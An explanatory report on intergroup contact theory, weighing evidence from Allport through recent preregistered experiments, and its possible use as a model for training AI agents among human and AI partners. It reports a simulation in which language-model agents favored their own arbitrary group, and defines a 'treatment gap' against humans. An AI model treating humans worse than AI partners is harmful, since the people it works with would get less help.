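# Intergroup contact theory as a model for training AI agents among humans

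## What contact theory says and what a mixed training population is

Intergroup contact theory is a body of work in social psychology about what happens when members of different groups meet. Its central claim, as the psychologist Gordon Allport formulated it in 1954, is that people become less prejudiced toward another group when they deal with its members as equals, work with them toward shared goals, and have the backing of whoever is in charge. Prejudice here means a negative attitude toward a group and its members, often based on a stereotype. In psychology, an in-group is a group a person identifies with, and an out-group is one the person does not belong to.

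Contact theory is about people, but it may be relevant to AI agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) because developers train many of them alongside partners, which could be humans as well as other AI systems. The reason to ask whether such training could work like contact is a simulation described in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Language-model agents favored their own group even though the groups were arbitrary, and the bias vanished when the researchers told them the other group was human. Nobody appears to have trained agents among humans and AIs to test contact theory itself, so the direct evidence is about either human attitudes or training experiments designed for other purposes, and the link between the two is an analogy.

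### From the merchant marine to Allport

American writers of the 1930s and 1940s disagreed about the effects of contact between races. Pettigrew and Tropp's *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006) cites one who expected contact on equal terms to breed suspicion and open conflict, and another who thought that prejudice grew "like a disease" between groups that lived apart. In support of the first view, an early study found that white students from the North who went to college in Alabama became, on average, more prejudiced against Black people with each year they spent there.

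After the U.S. Merchant Marine began to desegregate in the 1940s, the researcher I. N. Brophy questioned white seamen and built an index of prejudice from their answers. Birthplace and schooling mattered little, as Müller, Ninković and colleagues recount in their chapter *Intergroup Contact Theory*, but shared voyages mattered a good deal. Men who had never sailed with a Black crewmate scored highest on the index, and men with four or more such voyages scored lowest. Pettigrew (1998), in *Intergroup Contact Theory*, points out that the seamen had little choice about whom they sailed with. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the pattern arose because tolerant sailors sought out mixed crews.

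In 1947 the sociologist Robin Williams Jr. reviewed the research on group relations for the Social Science Research Council and drew 102 testable propositions from it. They included an early version of contact theory. Williams expected contact to reduce prejudice most when the two groups had similar status, interests and tasks, and when the situation let people get to know one another personally.

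The best early evidence came from public housing. In a study published in 1951, Morton Deutsch and Mary Evans Collins interviewed white housewives in four housing projects. Two projects in Newark put Black and white tenants in separate buildings. Two comparable projects in New York City assigned apartments without regard to race or the tenants' preferences. The white women in the New York projects thought better of their Black neighbors, and about 75 percent of them favored interracial housing, compared with 25 percent in Newark. When asked to name faults of Black people, the women in the desegregated buildings mentioned personal matters such as feelings of inferiority, while those in Newark used stereotypes such as "rowdy" and "dangerous". Because the New York tenants did not choose their neighbors, self-selection is a poor explanation of the gap. But the study compared two cities, and the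 women were not randomly assigned to them.

In a later housing study, about a third of the white tenants who only exchanged greetings with Black neighbors held favorable racial attitudes, compared with half of those who had conversations with them and three quarters of those who dealt with them in several ways.

Allport drew on this research in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). The passage that became the contact hypothesis, reproduced in Tufts University's *Intergroup contact*, is more guarded than most summaries. Allport wrote that prejudice "may be reduced" by "equal status contact between majority and minority groups in ...". He added that the effect is greatly enhanced by institutional support and by contact that helps people see their common interests and common humanity. He also wrote that prejudice "deeply rooted in the character structure of the individual" may not yield, an exception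 that Faith & Belief Forum's *Intergroup Contact Theory* (2020) keeps in its quotation.

### The four conditions

Later researchers condensed Allport's passage into four conditions, known as "Allport's conditions." Pettigrew took Allport to mean that contact has good effects only where all four hold. Pettigrew and Tropp later concluded from several hundred studies that the conditions help but are not essential.

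Equal status refers to people's standing within the situation, meaning whose contribution counts, who decides and who defers. Two nurses from different ethnic groups who hold the same grade and take turns running the shift have equal status on the ward, even if one comes from a much richer family. Pettigrew concedes that the term is hard to define and that researchers have used it differently, with some counting the status people bring from outside. Both groups also need to expect and perceive the equality, so a written rule is not enough if one side does not believe in it.

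A common goal is a result that members of both groups want and are working for. A soccer team with players from two communities has one, since everybody on it wants to win the season.

Cooperation means that the groups reach the goal by depending on each other's efforts, without competing along group lines. This is a separate requirement from sharing a goal, because players on that soccer team may all want to win and still fight along community lines over the starting places. The usual classroom example is psychologist Elliot Aronson's jigsaw method, in which each pupil learns one part of a lesson and teaches it to the others, so that nobody can finish the work alone.

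The last condition is support from authorities, law or custom. For example, a school provides this support when the head teacher tells parents and pupils that mixed classes are school policy and the staff act accordingly. This creates a norm of acceptance, so people who are friendly to members of the other group have less reason to fear disapproval from their own.

### How an agent trains among partners

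An agent of this kind follows a policy, a rule that takes in what the agent observes and gives a probability for each possible next action. The policy is usually a neural network whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In reinforcement learning, the developer defines a reward, a number that goes up when the task goes well, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

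Much of the research on training with partners uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen, carry onions to pots and deliver soup. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes a typical procedure. At the start of each episode, or round, the program draws a partner at random from a stored population and does not reveal to the agent which one it has drawn. The partner keeps the same policy throughout the episode. At every time step the agent and the partner each choose an action, and the kitchen changes in response to both. The program then computes a shared reward, a team reward that is identical for all partners, from the joint result. (The method also gives the agent a second reward for keeping its skills distinct.) An algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the predicted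 reward, then adjusts the agent's parameters slightly to make the actions that did better than predicted more likely.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, write the aim of this kind of training as a formula. In slightly simplified notation it is

*J*(π) = average of *S*(π, *p*) over partners *p* drawn from *P*

where π is the agent's policy, *P* is the population of partners, and *S*(π, *p*) is the total reward that the agent and partner *p* can expect to earn together in one episode. Training searches for the policy with the highest *J*.

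The formula has a consequence for populations that include both humans and AIs. Let *h* be the share of episodes with a human partner. Then *J* splits into two parts:

*J* = *h* × (average reward with humans) + (1 − *h*) × (average reward with AIs)

If one episode in a hundred has a human partner, and the rewards are otherwise equal, an agent that loses half the reward in every human episode lowers its total by only half a percent. Adding a few humans to the population therefore does little by itself. Their share of the episodes, or the weight the developer gives those episodes, determines how much the agent's conduct toward them counts.

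An agent can practice with a copy of itself, a method called self-play, but it then settles into habits that only its copy shares. Zhang and colleagues give an example from an Overcooked kitchen, where a cook stands below a pot, facing left, with an onion in hand. Some of their self-play agents tend to move left, and others tend to move up toward the pot. Neither choice is a mistake, but a partner that has only encountered one of them may well get in the way of the other. To address this, they trained a set of agents separately, saved copies of each at early, middle and late stages so that skill varied, froze them all, and trained a new agent against this population. They also tried the approach on a simpler task in which two agents must meet at the same one of two locations. When partner and layout were both unfamiliar, an agent trained by self-play across many layouts did about half as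 well as the agent trained against the population.

Because the partners are frozen, only one side learns from the encounter, whereas the white sailors and their Black crewmates could both change.

### Live, recorded and simulated humans

A mixed training population is the set of partners, some human and some AI, that an agent interacts with during training. In this research, "human" can mean three different things, and the claims a study can support depend on which it used.

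A live human acts in real time and responds to what the agent has just done. Training with live humans is the closest match to contact between people, but it is slow and expensive. The simulator that Zhang and colleagues used ran at about 30,000 frames a second on a single chip, enough to run some 150 games a second at the 200 time steps their human participants played. Those 73 participants earned about $19 an hour and took part only at the end, to test the finished agents. Ahmad and colleagues likewise trained with pretrained AI partners and brought in live players for evaluation.

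Recorded human behavior is cheaper to use than live participants. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the history of a real conversation, the model's reply and the user's next message. It compares the original reply with what the model would have produced had it already known the user's reaction, and trains the model on the difference. The experiments in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also rely on a fixed set of past conversations, and the paper describes a live loop, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its current users, as a future step. The drawback of recordings is that the person reacted to an old reply and cannot react to whatever the agent tries now.

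A simulated human is a model that stands in for a person. It may be a network that imitates recorded play, such as the human proxy Ahmad and colleagues used to test their agent. For chat assistants, it is usually a user simulator, a language model that plays the part of the user, as *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulators with 451 real participants and found that the simulators still differ substantially from people. A simulated human may also be a set of equations. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) contains a learning algorithm designed for "mixed populations", but its humans are mathematical models of how people weigh gains and losses.

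By the strict definition, none of these studies trained an agent in a mixed population with live humans, though they come close in different ways.

A separate line of work uses AI as a go-between for human groups. *GroupEnvoy* (2026), for instance, presents a conversational agent that speaks for an out-group, in the hope that people will feel less anxious about meeting the group's real members. That work concerns humans' attitudes toward other humans, whereas this report concerns possible changes in an agent's conduct toward humans.

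### The analogy and the treatment gap

The correspondence between the two settings looks like this:

| Element | Between people | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Group | A social category, such as race, religion or nationality | Partner type: human or AI |
| Contact | Face-to-face or mediated interaction between members of different groups | Episodes in which the agent and a human partner act in the same task |
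| Prejudice | A negative attitude toward a group and its members | A treatment gap to the disadvantage of humans |
| Authority | Law, custom, employers, teachers | The developer, who sets the rules and the reward |
| Outcome | Less prejudice toward the people met and toward their group | A smaller treatment gap, with the partners met and with other humans |

Some rows fit better than others. A head teacher can support mixed classes but cannot directly change what the pupils want, whereas a developer who sets the reward does something close to that. The row for groups also requires that the agent can tell humans from AIs, by a label or by how they act. Otherwise, it cannot treat them differently as groups. In the Overcooked procedure, the agent receives no label for its partner, so it could tell them apart only by how they act.

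The treatment gap takes the place of prejudice in this scheme. It is the cooperation to expect from an agent toward AI partners, minus the cooperation to expect from it toward human partners, when both behave alike in the task:

gap = E[*C* | AI partner, conduct *b*] − E[*C* | human partner, conduct *b*]

*C* is a measure of cooperation, such as the share of points the agent gives away or how often it helps. *b* is what the partner does, and E is the expected value. Suppose an agent shares 60 percent of its points with AI partners that returned its last favor, and 45 percent with humans who did the same. The gap is 15 percentage points in favor of AIs. A gap of zero means equal treatment, and a negative gap means the agent treats humans better.

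Equal conduct is the most important condition. People are often slower than programs and have different habits in a kitchen. An agent that coordinates badly with them for that reason lacks skill, which more practice may fix, and it would coordinate just as badly with an AI that moved the same way. To separate lack of skill from bias, an experimenter can have the partner follow one script and change only the label "human" or "AI". Reporting the averages for humans and for AIs along with the difference is also wise, since the gap can close because the agent has become less helpful to AIs.

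We can compute the treatment gap from a record of the agent's actions, without assuming that the agent likes or dislikes anyone or settling whether machines feel anything. Prejudice in Allport's sense is an attitude, and psychologists commonly ask people about theirs. A language model can answer the same questions, but people dispute whether its answers express an attitude.

The simulation by Wang and colleagues comes close to such a measurement. They divided 64 language-model agents into two arbitrary groups. Each agent then split points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options, which ranged from favoring one recipient to favoring the other, with even-handed choices in the middle. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents tended to favor their own. When the instructions described the other group as entirely human, the choices moved back to the middle. On this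 test, the agents treated humans and fellow agents almost equally before anyone had tried to reduce the gap. However, the "humans" existed only in the instructions, and the agents did not learn among them.

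## How much contact reduces prejudice between people

Contact reduces prejudice on average, by an estimated 0.4 standard deviations (σ) or so in the best-known review and about 0.1σ in a recent review of preregistered experiments. Both reviews are meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies into a weighted average. Because the studies use different scales, reviewers first convert each result into standard deviations of the outcome. If scores on a prejudice questionnaire have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.1σ is a drop of two points.

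The evidence from people is the main reason to think that contact might work on AI agents, so the size of the effect matters. A weak effect in people gives little reason to expect a strong one in agents.

### The 2006 review

Pettigrew and Tropp looked for every study written between 1940 and 2000 that related face-to-face contact between members of distinct groups to the prejudice of the individuals involved. They left out studies that only recorded how close two groups lived, because neighbors may never speak. They found 515 studies with 713 separate samples and about 250,000 people in 38 countries.

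The average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −.21, and 94 percent of the samples showed less prejudice among people with more contact. A correlation *r* converts to standard deviations by the formula

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

Ignoring the minus sign, *r* = .21 gives .42 / .978, or about 0.43σ. This is a rough equivalent, because the formula is meant for comparing two groups of equal size and most of these studies were surveys.

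The larger difficulty is showing that contact causes the lower prejudice. Surveys and field studies made up 71 percent of the collection, and true experiments only 5 percent. In a survey, the correlation could arise because tolerant people seek out contact. Pettigrew and Tropp offered two pieces of evidence against this explanation. The correlation was stronger where people had no choice about the contact (−.28) than where they had full choice (−.22), the opposite of what self-selection would produce. It was stronger still in the experiments, at −.34, or about 0.71σ.

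They also checked for publication bias, the tendency of studies with significant results to be published more often than others. Unpublished work, mostly dissertations, showed a slightly stronger correlation than published work, and four other tests gave little cause for concern. But when a sixth test adjusted for missing small studies with weak results, the overall effect was no longer significant (−.02), though a modest effect (−.11) remained among 118 samples with good control groups.

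Many psychologists considered the question of whether contact reduces prejudice settled. Miles Hewstone had already written in 2003 that, thanks to Pettigrew and Tropp's work, the answer was "an emphatic 'yes'".

### Randomized experiments

Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated*, quote Hewstone's verdict and then apply a stricter standard. They included only studies in which the researchers assigned contact at random and measured the outcome at least a day after the contact began. Eight reports from the 2006 collection met both criteria, and newer work up to July 2016 brought the total to 27 studies.

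Contact still reduced prejudice when people were randomly assigned to it. Of the 27 comparisons with a measurable effect size, 24 favored contact, and the average effect was 0.39 standard deviations. Contact improved attitudes toward people with disabilities the most. For race, ethnicity, religion and immigration, the average effect was 0.25 standard deviations. No study of racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25.

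The larger studies found smaller effects. Extrapolating this trend to an infinitely large study gives an effect of about zero, with a wide margin of error. The three studies whose researchers filed an analysis plan in advance found an average effect of 0.016 standard deviations, compared with 0.451 for the rest. Three studies are too few to settle much, especially as they had little in common: doorstep conversations about transgender people in Miami, computer classes for Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria, and shared rooms in the Norwegian army.

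The economist Gwen-Jirō Clochard has since extended this collection. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, reports that a 2024 version covered 44 papers, with an average effect of 0.22σ overall and about 0.13σ in the 13 preregistered studies. The latest version, in *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026), covers 61 papers with 209 outcomes and more than 30,000 people, all in experiments with in-person contact. The average effect is 0.29σ, but the preregistered studies again average about half that, 0.15σ. Two methods of correcting for selective reporting lower the overall average to 0.24σ and 0.17σ.

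### Why preregistration shrinks the estimate

Publication bias distorts results most when studies are small. The experimental samples in the 2006 review averaged about 82 people. In a simple comparison of 41 people who had contact with 41 who did not, the standard error is √(2/41), or 0.22σ, so an estimate has to exceed about 0.43σ to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1σ, such a study could reach significance only by overestimating it more than fourfold. When only the significant studies are published, the published average ends up far too high. Large studies can detect small effects without overestimating them so much, which is why reviewers worry when larger studies find smaller effects.

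The other problem is selective reporting within a study. If a researcher measures ten unrelated attitudes and contact has changed none of them, there is still about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one result will be significant at the 5 percent level. The researcher may then write the paper around that result.

Preregistration helps with both. Researchers post a description of the experiment before they run it, including the primary outcomes, the ones they will judge it by. Other people can then find the experiment even if nobody publishes it, and can see which outcomes the researchers chose in advance.

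Lowe used these records to build a new sample. Of 2,483 entries in three registries up to the end of 2023, 53 described experiments that randomized contact between existing groups and measured prejudice or relations between the groups. Lowe found results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries, and counted only effects on primary outcomes. In this sample, the smaller studies did not report noticeably larger effects.

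Twenty-five of the experiments isolate the effect of contact, for example by placing some people in mixed sports teams and others in teams drawn from one group. Their average effect is 0.08σ. If half the people without contact would give a tolerant answer to a yes-or-no question, an effect of that size would raise the share to 54 percent. In 22 experiments, researchers compared people in a broader program, such as job training in mixed classes, with people who got no program. The average effect in these is 0.13σ, but some of it may come from other parts of the program, such as the training.

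The last column of this table converts the averages into ranks, assuming attitudes follow a bell curve. A person in the middle of the group without contact is more tolerant than 50 percent of that group.

| Review | What it includes | Average effect | Share of people without contact who are less tolerant than the average person with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43σ | 67% |
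| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 randomized studies with delayed outcomes | 0.39σ | 65% |
| Clochard | 61 papers on randomized in-person contact | 0.29σ | 61% |
| Lowe, broader programs | 22 preregistered experiments | 0.13σ | 55% |
| Lowe, contact alone | 25 preregistered experiments | 0.08σ | 53% |

Bias may not explain the whole decline, because the preregistered experiments also cover more adults and more poor countries. But 13 of these experiments appear in both Lowe's review and Clochard's 2024 version, so the two can be compared on the same experiments. Clochard's figures for them average 0.12σ, and Lowe's average 0.04σ. Lowe attributes the gap to coding each experiment differently, which includes counting only primary outcomes and other choices, such as which groups to compare. Some bias may remain in Lowe's estimate, since Lowe could find no results for 12 eligible experiments.

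Pettigrew has defended the theory, calling it "one of the best-supported theories in social psychology" in a 2021 book that Lowe quotes, and arguing in 2016 that the most rigorous studies show the largest effects. The disagreement is partly about what rigor means. In the 2006 review, it meant random assignment, reliable questionnaires and control groups with little earlier contact. These improve a study but don't prevent selective reporting. A small experiment with an excellent questionnaire may be the only one of five that anybody wrote up. For a program whose organizers name their outcome in advance, 0.1σ is therefore a better guess than 0.4σ.

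Lowe does not conclude that schools or governments should give up on contact. Mixing people often costs little, and it is unclear whether any other way of reducing prejudice would do better under the same scrutiny.

In seven of Lowe's experiments the groups met online, in six of them only by text message, and the effects were about 0.25σ larger than in person. This result is especially relevant to AI because people mostly deal with language models through text. Online meetings may make people less anxious. Online participants may also pay more attention to the survey, or guess what the researchers hope to hear. Six of the seven experiments paired supporters of rival political parties, so the difference may not carry over to other groups.

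### What to expect from a new program

An average over past programs is not a forecast for the next one, because programs differ. Lowe's statistical model has two layers. Each program *k* has its own true effect τₖ, and the experiment measures it with some error. The true effects in turn follow a bell curve:

τₖ ~ N(τ, *s*²)

Here τ is the average effect across all programs and *s* is the spread of true effects around it. Lowe estimates τ at 0.08σ and *s* at roughly 0.1σ for contact alone. If those values were exact, about 21 percent of programs would have a true effect below zero. Both values are uncertain, which widens the range and raises the chance of a negative effect to roughly one in four.

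A new program's effect has an even chance of falling between about 0 and 0.15σ, and a 95 percent chance of falling between about −0.2σ and 0.35σ. These ranges, called predictive intervals, describe the program's true effect rather than a noisy measurement of it, so a negative value means that participants would have been less prejudiced without the program. Clochard found only 8 significantly negative results among 209 outcomes, which is consistent with Lowe's predictions because most of the negative effects Lowe predicts are too small for a typical experiment to detect.

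### Whether Allport's conditions make a difference

If some programs work much better than others, Allport's conditions (equal status, common goals, cooperation and support from authorities) are the obvious explanation to test. Pettigrew and Tropp wanted to rate all their studies on each condition, but most reports gave too little detail, so they singled out 134 samples from programs designed to meet the conditions. The correlation between contact and prejudice averaged −.287 in those samples and −.204 in the other 562, equivalent to effects of about 0.60σ and 0.42σ. Studies of the designed programs also tended to use better measures, but a difference remained after Pettigrew and Tropp allowed for that.

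So the conditions seemed to help when combined, but contact without them was still associated with lower prejudice. In a South African study from the last years of apartheid, white housewives who had close contact with their Black domestic workers held slightly better views of Africans in general (*r* = −.09), even though the two groups had unequal status.

Pettigrew and Tropp rated each condition separately within the 134 samples. None of common goals, cooperation or equal status predicted a larger effect. The 31 samples with support from authorities alone averaged −.286, and the 103 with two or more conditions averaged −.290. Pettigrew and Tropp caution against concluding that authorities' support alone accounts for the benefit. All 134 samples came from programs designed to be favorable, and the raters credited a condition only where it was explicit, so some of the 31 may have had conditions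 that their reports left out. The conditions also tended to occur together, with at least three of the four present in 72 percent of the samples, which makes their effects hard to separate. Pettigrew and Tropp add that official support for contact between competing or unequal groups can increase hostility.

The randomized studies were not much more informative. Of the 27 that Paluck, Green and Green collected, 26 had the approval of an authority, since programs in schools or armies are hard to run without it. Seventeen seemed to involve equal status, 14 cooperation and 12 a common goal. None deliberately varied a condition, and the reviewers concluded that the studies could not show whether the conditions were necessary.

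Lowe found less support for the conditions. Fourteen of the experiments that isolate contact took place in person and met all four conditions, and their average effect was slightly smaller than that of the full set. The average was about 0.05σ in the ten that also lasted at least four hours. Neither the number of conditions met nor the hours of contact predicted how well a program worked.

Defenders of the theory could object that some programs meet its conditions only on paper. To test this, Clochard had people recruited online read how the participants in each experiment had met and score each condition from 0 to 100. No program averaged above 90 on any condition, although nearly all the papers claimed to meet at least one. The scores still did not support the theory, because programs with higher scores for common goals had smaller effects and equal status made no clear difference. Clochard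 warns against reading the result on common goals as causal. Scores for that condition ranged from 43 to 86, so the collection contains no program in which people had no common goals at all.

All these comparisons share the weakness that a program with common goals also differs from one without them in its participants, setting, length and much else. Randomizing a single condition within one setting is more convincing, and Lowe notes that the few experiments of this kind tend to favor the condition they test. Even then, as Clochard points out, changing one feature of a meeting between people usually changes others. For example, rivals in a match are also less likely to become friends. A developer has more control, and can train the same agent with the same partners under a shared reward and then, starting again from the same parameters, under separate rewards.

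### Soldiers and schoolchildren

The hardest cases for the theory are two pairs of experiments with long contact under nearly ideal conditions. Lowe describes all four.

In Norway, researchers randomly assigned recruits to rooms for the eight weeks of boot camp. The soldiers had the same rank, wore the same uniform, depended on each other to complete their tasks and answered to officers who enforced the rules. Lowe counts every hour of the eight weeks as contact, for a total of 1,344 hours. Henning Finseraas and Andreas Kotsadam studied 577 soldiers, some of whom shared a room with members of ethnic minorities. Those soldiers came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but their views did not change on whether immigrants should get the same welfare benefits or whether immigration makes Norway a better place to live. In a study of 781 recruits, Gordon Dahl and colleagues found that men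 who had roomed with women held more egalitarian views at the end of boot camp, but the difference was gone six months later.

In two Hungarian experiments, Felix Elwert and colleagues randomly decided which pupils would share a desk, in one to mix ethnic groups and in the other to mix boys and girls. Each study had more than 2,000 pupils, with an average age of 12, who sat side by side for about 180 to 420 hours. The researchers detected no effect on discrimination or friendships between ethnic groups in the first study, or on beliefs about the other sex's ability or the wish to work in mixed teams in the second. Even an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would have justified changing the seating chart, since doing so costs almost nothing.

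These experiments measured what a shared room or desk adds to the contact that everyone had anyway, so their results shouldn't be read as showing that contact does nothing. A recruit in an all-majority room still trained in a mixed army, and a pupil with a deskmate from the same group still sat in a mixed class. Pettigrew and Tropp had found the same problem in older work, where the average correlation was −.24 when the control group had no earlier contact with the other group and −.14 when it had a lot.

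That explanation does not fit every disappointing result. In Afghanistan, Yang-Yang Zhou and Jason Lyall compared locals who took a vocational course alongside migrants with locals who took no course. After more than 300 hours of contact, the course had not changed how locals felt about migrants or behaved toward them, and the estimates were precise enough to make a sizable effect unlikely.

### Whether people change or only differ

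Besides experiments, surveys that follow the same people year after year provide evidence on cause and effect. They let researchers check whether a person's attitudes improve after that person's contact increases. For a long time such studies seemed to support contact theory, but newer analyses of the same kind of data mostly do not.

The trouble is that two different patterns can look alike. Suppose Anna has many friends from another group and thinks well of the group every year, while Ben has none and thinks badly of it every year. Contact and attitudes go together perfectly in this pair, yet neither person has changed. Their upbringing or personality might explain both the friendships and the opinions. To set such stable differences aside, researchers split each answer into three parts:

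contact of person *i* in year *t* = average for year *t* + person *i*'s usual difference from the average + person *i*'s deviation in year *t*

They split attitudes the same way, then test whether someone who had more contact than usual in one year shows better attitudes than usual in the next. Most researchers previously used the cross-lagged panel model, which does not separate a person's usual level from the yearly deviations, so lasting differences between people like Anna and Ben can look like change.

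In *Does Intergroup Contact Foster Solidarity With the Disadvantaged?*, Sengupta, Reimer and colleagues (2023) applied the newer method to seven yearly surveys of 22,646 New Zealanders of European descent. They measured contact by the hours people had spent with Māori friends in the past week and, separately, by how often they had good interactions with Māori. They also measured support for Māori protests, for policies that promote Māori culture and for policies that redress material inequality. People with more contact were more supportive overall. But a year of unusually high contact did not lead to greater support the next year, and the sample was large enough to detect even a very small change.

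A person can like their Māori neighbors and still oppose giving Māori ownership of the seabed, so political support is not the same as low prejudice. In *Replicating and extending Sengupta et al. (2023)*, Hodson and Meleady (2024) repeated the analysis with bias against out-groups as the outcome and again found no change within individuals.

Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence*. They ran three models on each of 31 datasets from 21 published studies, with 33,348 people in all. In the older model, contact predicted later attitudes, as the literature had reported. The effect vanished in both models that control more strongly for unmeasured traits. One such trait might be an authoritarian outlook, which could lead people both to avoid and to dislike other groups.

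These results weaken much of the survey evidence for the theory, but they do not show that contact has no effect. As Friehs and colleagues acknowledge, randomized experiments are the best evidence on causes, and those usually find that contact reduces prejudice. The surveys can also miss real effects. If a school friendship permanently changed someone's attitudes before the first questionnaire, the model includes that change in the person's usual level of prejudice. An effect that fades within weeks would not show up a year later. And if most people's contact hardly varies from year to year, there is little change from which to estimate an effect.

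Sengupta and colleagues doubt that experiments with assigned meetings capture what contact theory is about, which is growing intimacy and eventually friendship. It may well be that contact arranged by researchers has a small effect, while ordinary changes in people's social lives have no effect that a yearly survey can detect.

Stable differences between individuals are much easier to rule out with a learning agent. A developer can make several copies of one agent, train half in a mixed population and half with AI partners only, and measure the treatment gap in each. The copies start identical, so upbringing and personality cannot explain a difference between the two halves.

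## How contact changes a person and how a partner changes a learning agent

Allport's hypothesis specified when contact should reduce prejudice but not how. The mechanism matters for AI agents because they may lack some of the psychological traits that contact affects in people. A learning agent can probably benefit too if contact mainly corrects mistaken beliefs, since training constantly adjusts what the agent expects. But if contact mainly reduces anxiety and starts friendships, an agent may have no anxiety to reduce and no capacity for friendship.

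### Knowledge, anxiety and empathy

Early theorists thought contact reduced prejudice by teaching people about the other group. In the mid-twentieth-century United States, reformers promoted "Brotherhood Dinners" each February, where members of different groups could learn how similar they were. Psychologists later added two other explanations. Meeting someone from an out-group makes many people anxious, and the anxiety may fade with practice. Contact may also increase empathy, including the ability to take the other person's point of view.

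Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, tested all three explanations by pooling 54 studies. Each explanation involves a mediator, a step between contact and lower prejudice. For each mediator, they estimated *a*, the link from contact to the mediator, and *b*, the link from the mediator to prejudice among people with the same amount of contact. The product *a* × *b* is the part of the association between contact and prejudice that runs through the mediator. For anxiety, it is −.29 × .31, or about −.09. The total correlation in those samples is −.29, so anxiety accounts for roughly 31 percent of it.

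| Mediator | Samples | People | Contact to mediator (*a*) | Mediator to prejudice (*b*) | Share of the association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 17 | 2,543 | +.22 | −.08 | 6% |
| Anxiety | 60 | 13,343 | −.29 | +.31 | 31% |
| Empathy | 14 | 2,362 | +.35 | −.32 | 30% |

Knowledge explains little of the association between contact and prejudice. People with more contact know more about the other group, but those who know more are barely less prejudiced. Anxiety and empathy overlap, and in the nine samples that allowed a joint analysis, they together accounted for about half of the association. Pettigrew and Tropp suspect that anxiety has to fall before empathy and knowledge can do much to reduce prejudice, but they left that sequence for later experiments to test.

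These figures are correlations, so they have the same weakness as the surveys in the previous section. The figures for the three mediators also come from partly different sets of studies. The low share for knowledge is still striking, because knowledge is the mediator with the most obvious counterpart in a machine.

### Behavior, friendship and one's own group

In 1998, Pettigrew had already proposed a wider list of four processes. One is learning about the out-group, and he explained why it often has less effect than hoped. The psychologists Rothbart and John reviewed the research on stereotypes and concluded that counterexamples change a stereotype only when the behavior flatly contradicts it, people see that behavior often and in many situations, and those who show it seem typical of their group. Most meetings do not meet all these conditions.

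Another process starts with behavior. A new situation, such as a mixed work crew, requires people to act in a friendly way, and some of them later revise their attitudes to match. Repetition and rewards help. Pettigrew calls this "a benign form of behavior modification", which also fairly describes reinforcement learning. In people, the new attitude may outlast the reward, but with an agent we can only check whether the new behavior persists when the partners or the task change.

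Pettigrew gives friendship the most weight. In surveys from 1988, more than 3,800 members of majority groups in France, Great Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany said whether they had friends from other groups. Those who had such friends scored lower on five measures of prejudice. Because prejudiced people also avoid these friendships, Pettigrew estimated the effects in both directions at once. The path from friendship to lower prejudice (−.21) was stronger than the path from prejudice to fewer friendships (−.14). The estimate assumes that living in a mixed neighborhood affects prejudice only by making friendships more likely. Based on these results, Pettigrew proposed adding a fifth condition to Allport's four, that the situation must give people the chance to become friends.

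The last process is a reappraisal of one's own group. People who get to know outsiders may start to see their own customs as one of several ways of doing things. In the European surveys, people with friends from other groups expressed less national pride. Spending less time with one's own group may be part of the reason. In a laboratory study by Wilder and Thompson, people who had less contact with their in-group showed less bias against the out-group.

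Training has a rough parallel to that experiment. If the number of episodes is fixed, each episode with a human partner replaces one with an AI partner, so the agent gets less practice in habits that only AI partners share, like those of the self-play cooks who always step left. The agent should become easier for humans to work with. Nobody appears to have tested whether it would also treat humans more fairly when they behave just as AI partners do.

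### Choosing a partner by color

Learning about others is easier to study in machines than in people. An agent that has trained with many partners acts as if it expected more reward from some kinds of partner than from others, and each new episode can correct that expectation. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied this in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (2021) by letting agents choose partners whose color gave a clue to how well they would cooperate.

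Statistical discrimination means choosing partners by a visible trait that predicts their quality, instead of by their own conduct. For example, an employer who cannot observe how hard applicants work may judge them by the neighborhood they live in. Economists contrast this with taste-based discrimination, in which the employer simply prefers one group. The DeepMind agents had no built-in taste for either color, so any consistent preference had to come from their training.

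The theoretical part of the study is a game in which two partners each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns *R* = 3. A cooperator whose partner defects earns *S* = 0, and a defector earns 1 whatever the partner does. Economists call this game a stag hunt. There is no reason to cheat a cooperative partner, so the difficulty lies in finding one. The game lasts *k* rounds, and ρ is the probability that the first partner an agent picks will cooperate. The researchers compared four ways of choosing, all by agents that cooperate themselves:

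| How the agent chooses | Total payoff | *k* = 2, ρ = 0.5 | *k* = 8, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By color alone | *k*(ρ*R* + (1 − ρ)*S*) | 3 | 12 |
| By color, but leaves a partner that defects | *kR* − ((1 − ρ)/ρ)(1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ)(*R* − *S*) | 3.75 | about 21 |
| By color at first, then watches everyone and picks cooperators | (*k* − 1)*R* + ρ*R* + (1 − ρ)*S* | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| With perfect knowledge | *kR* | 6 | 24 |

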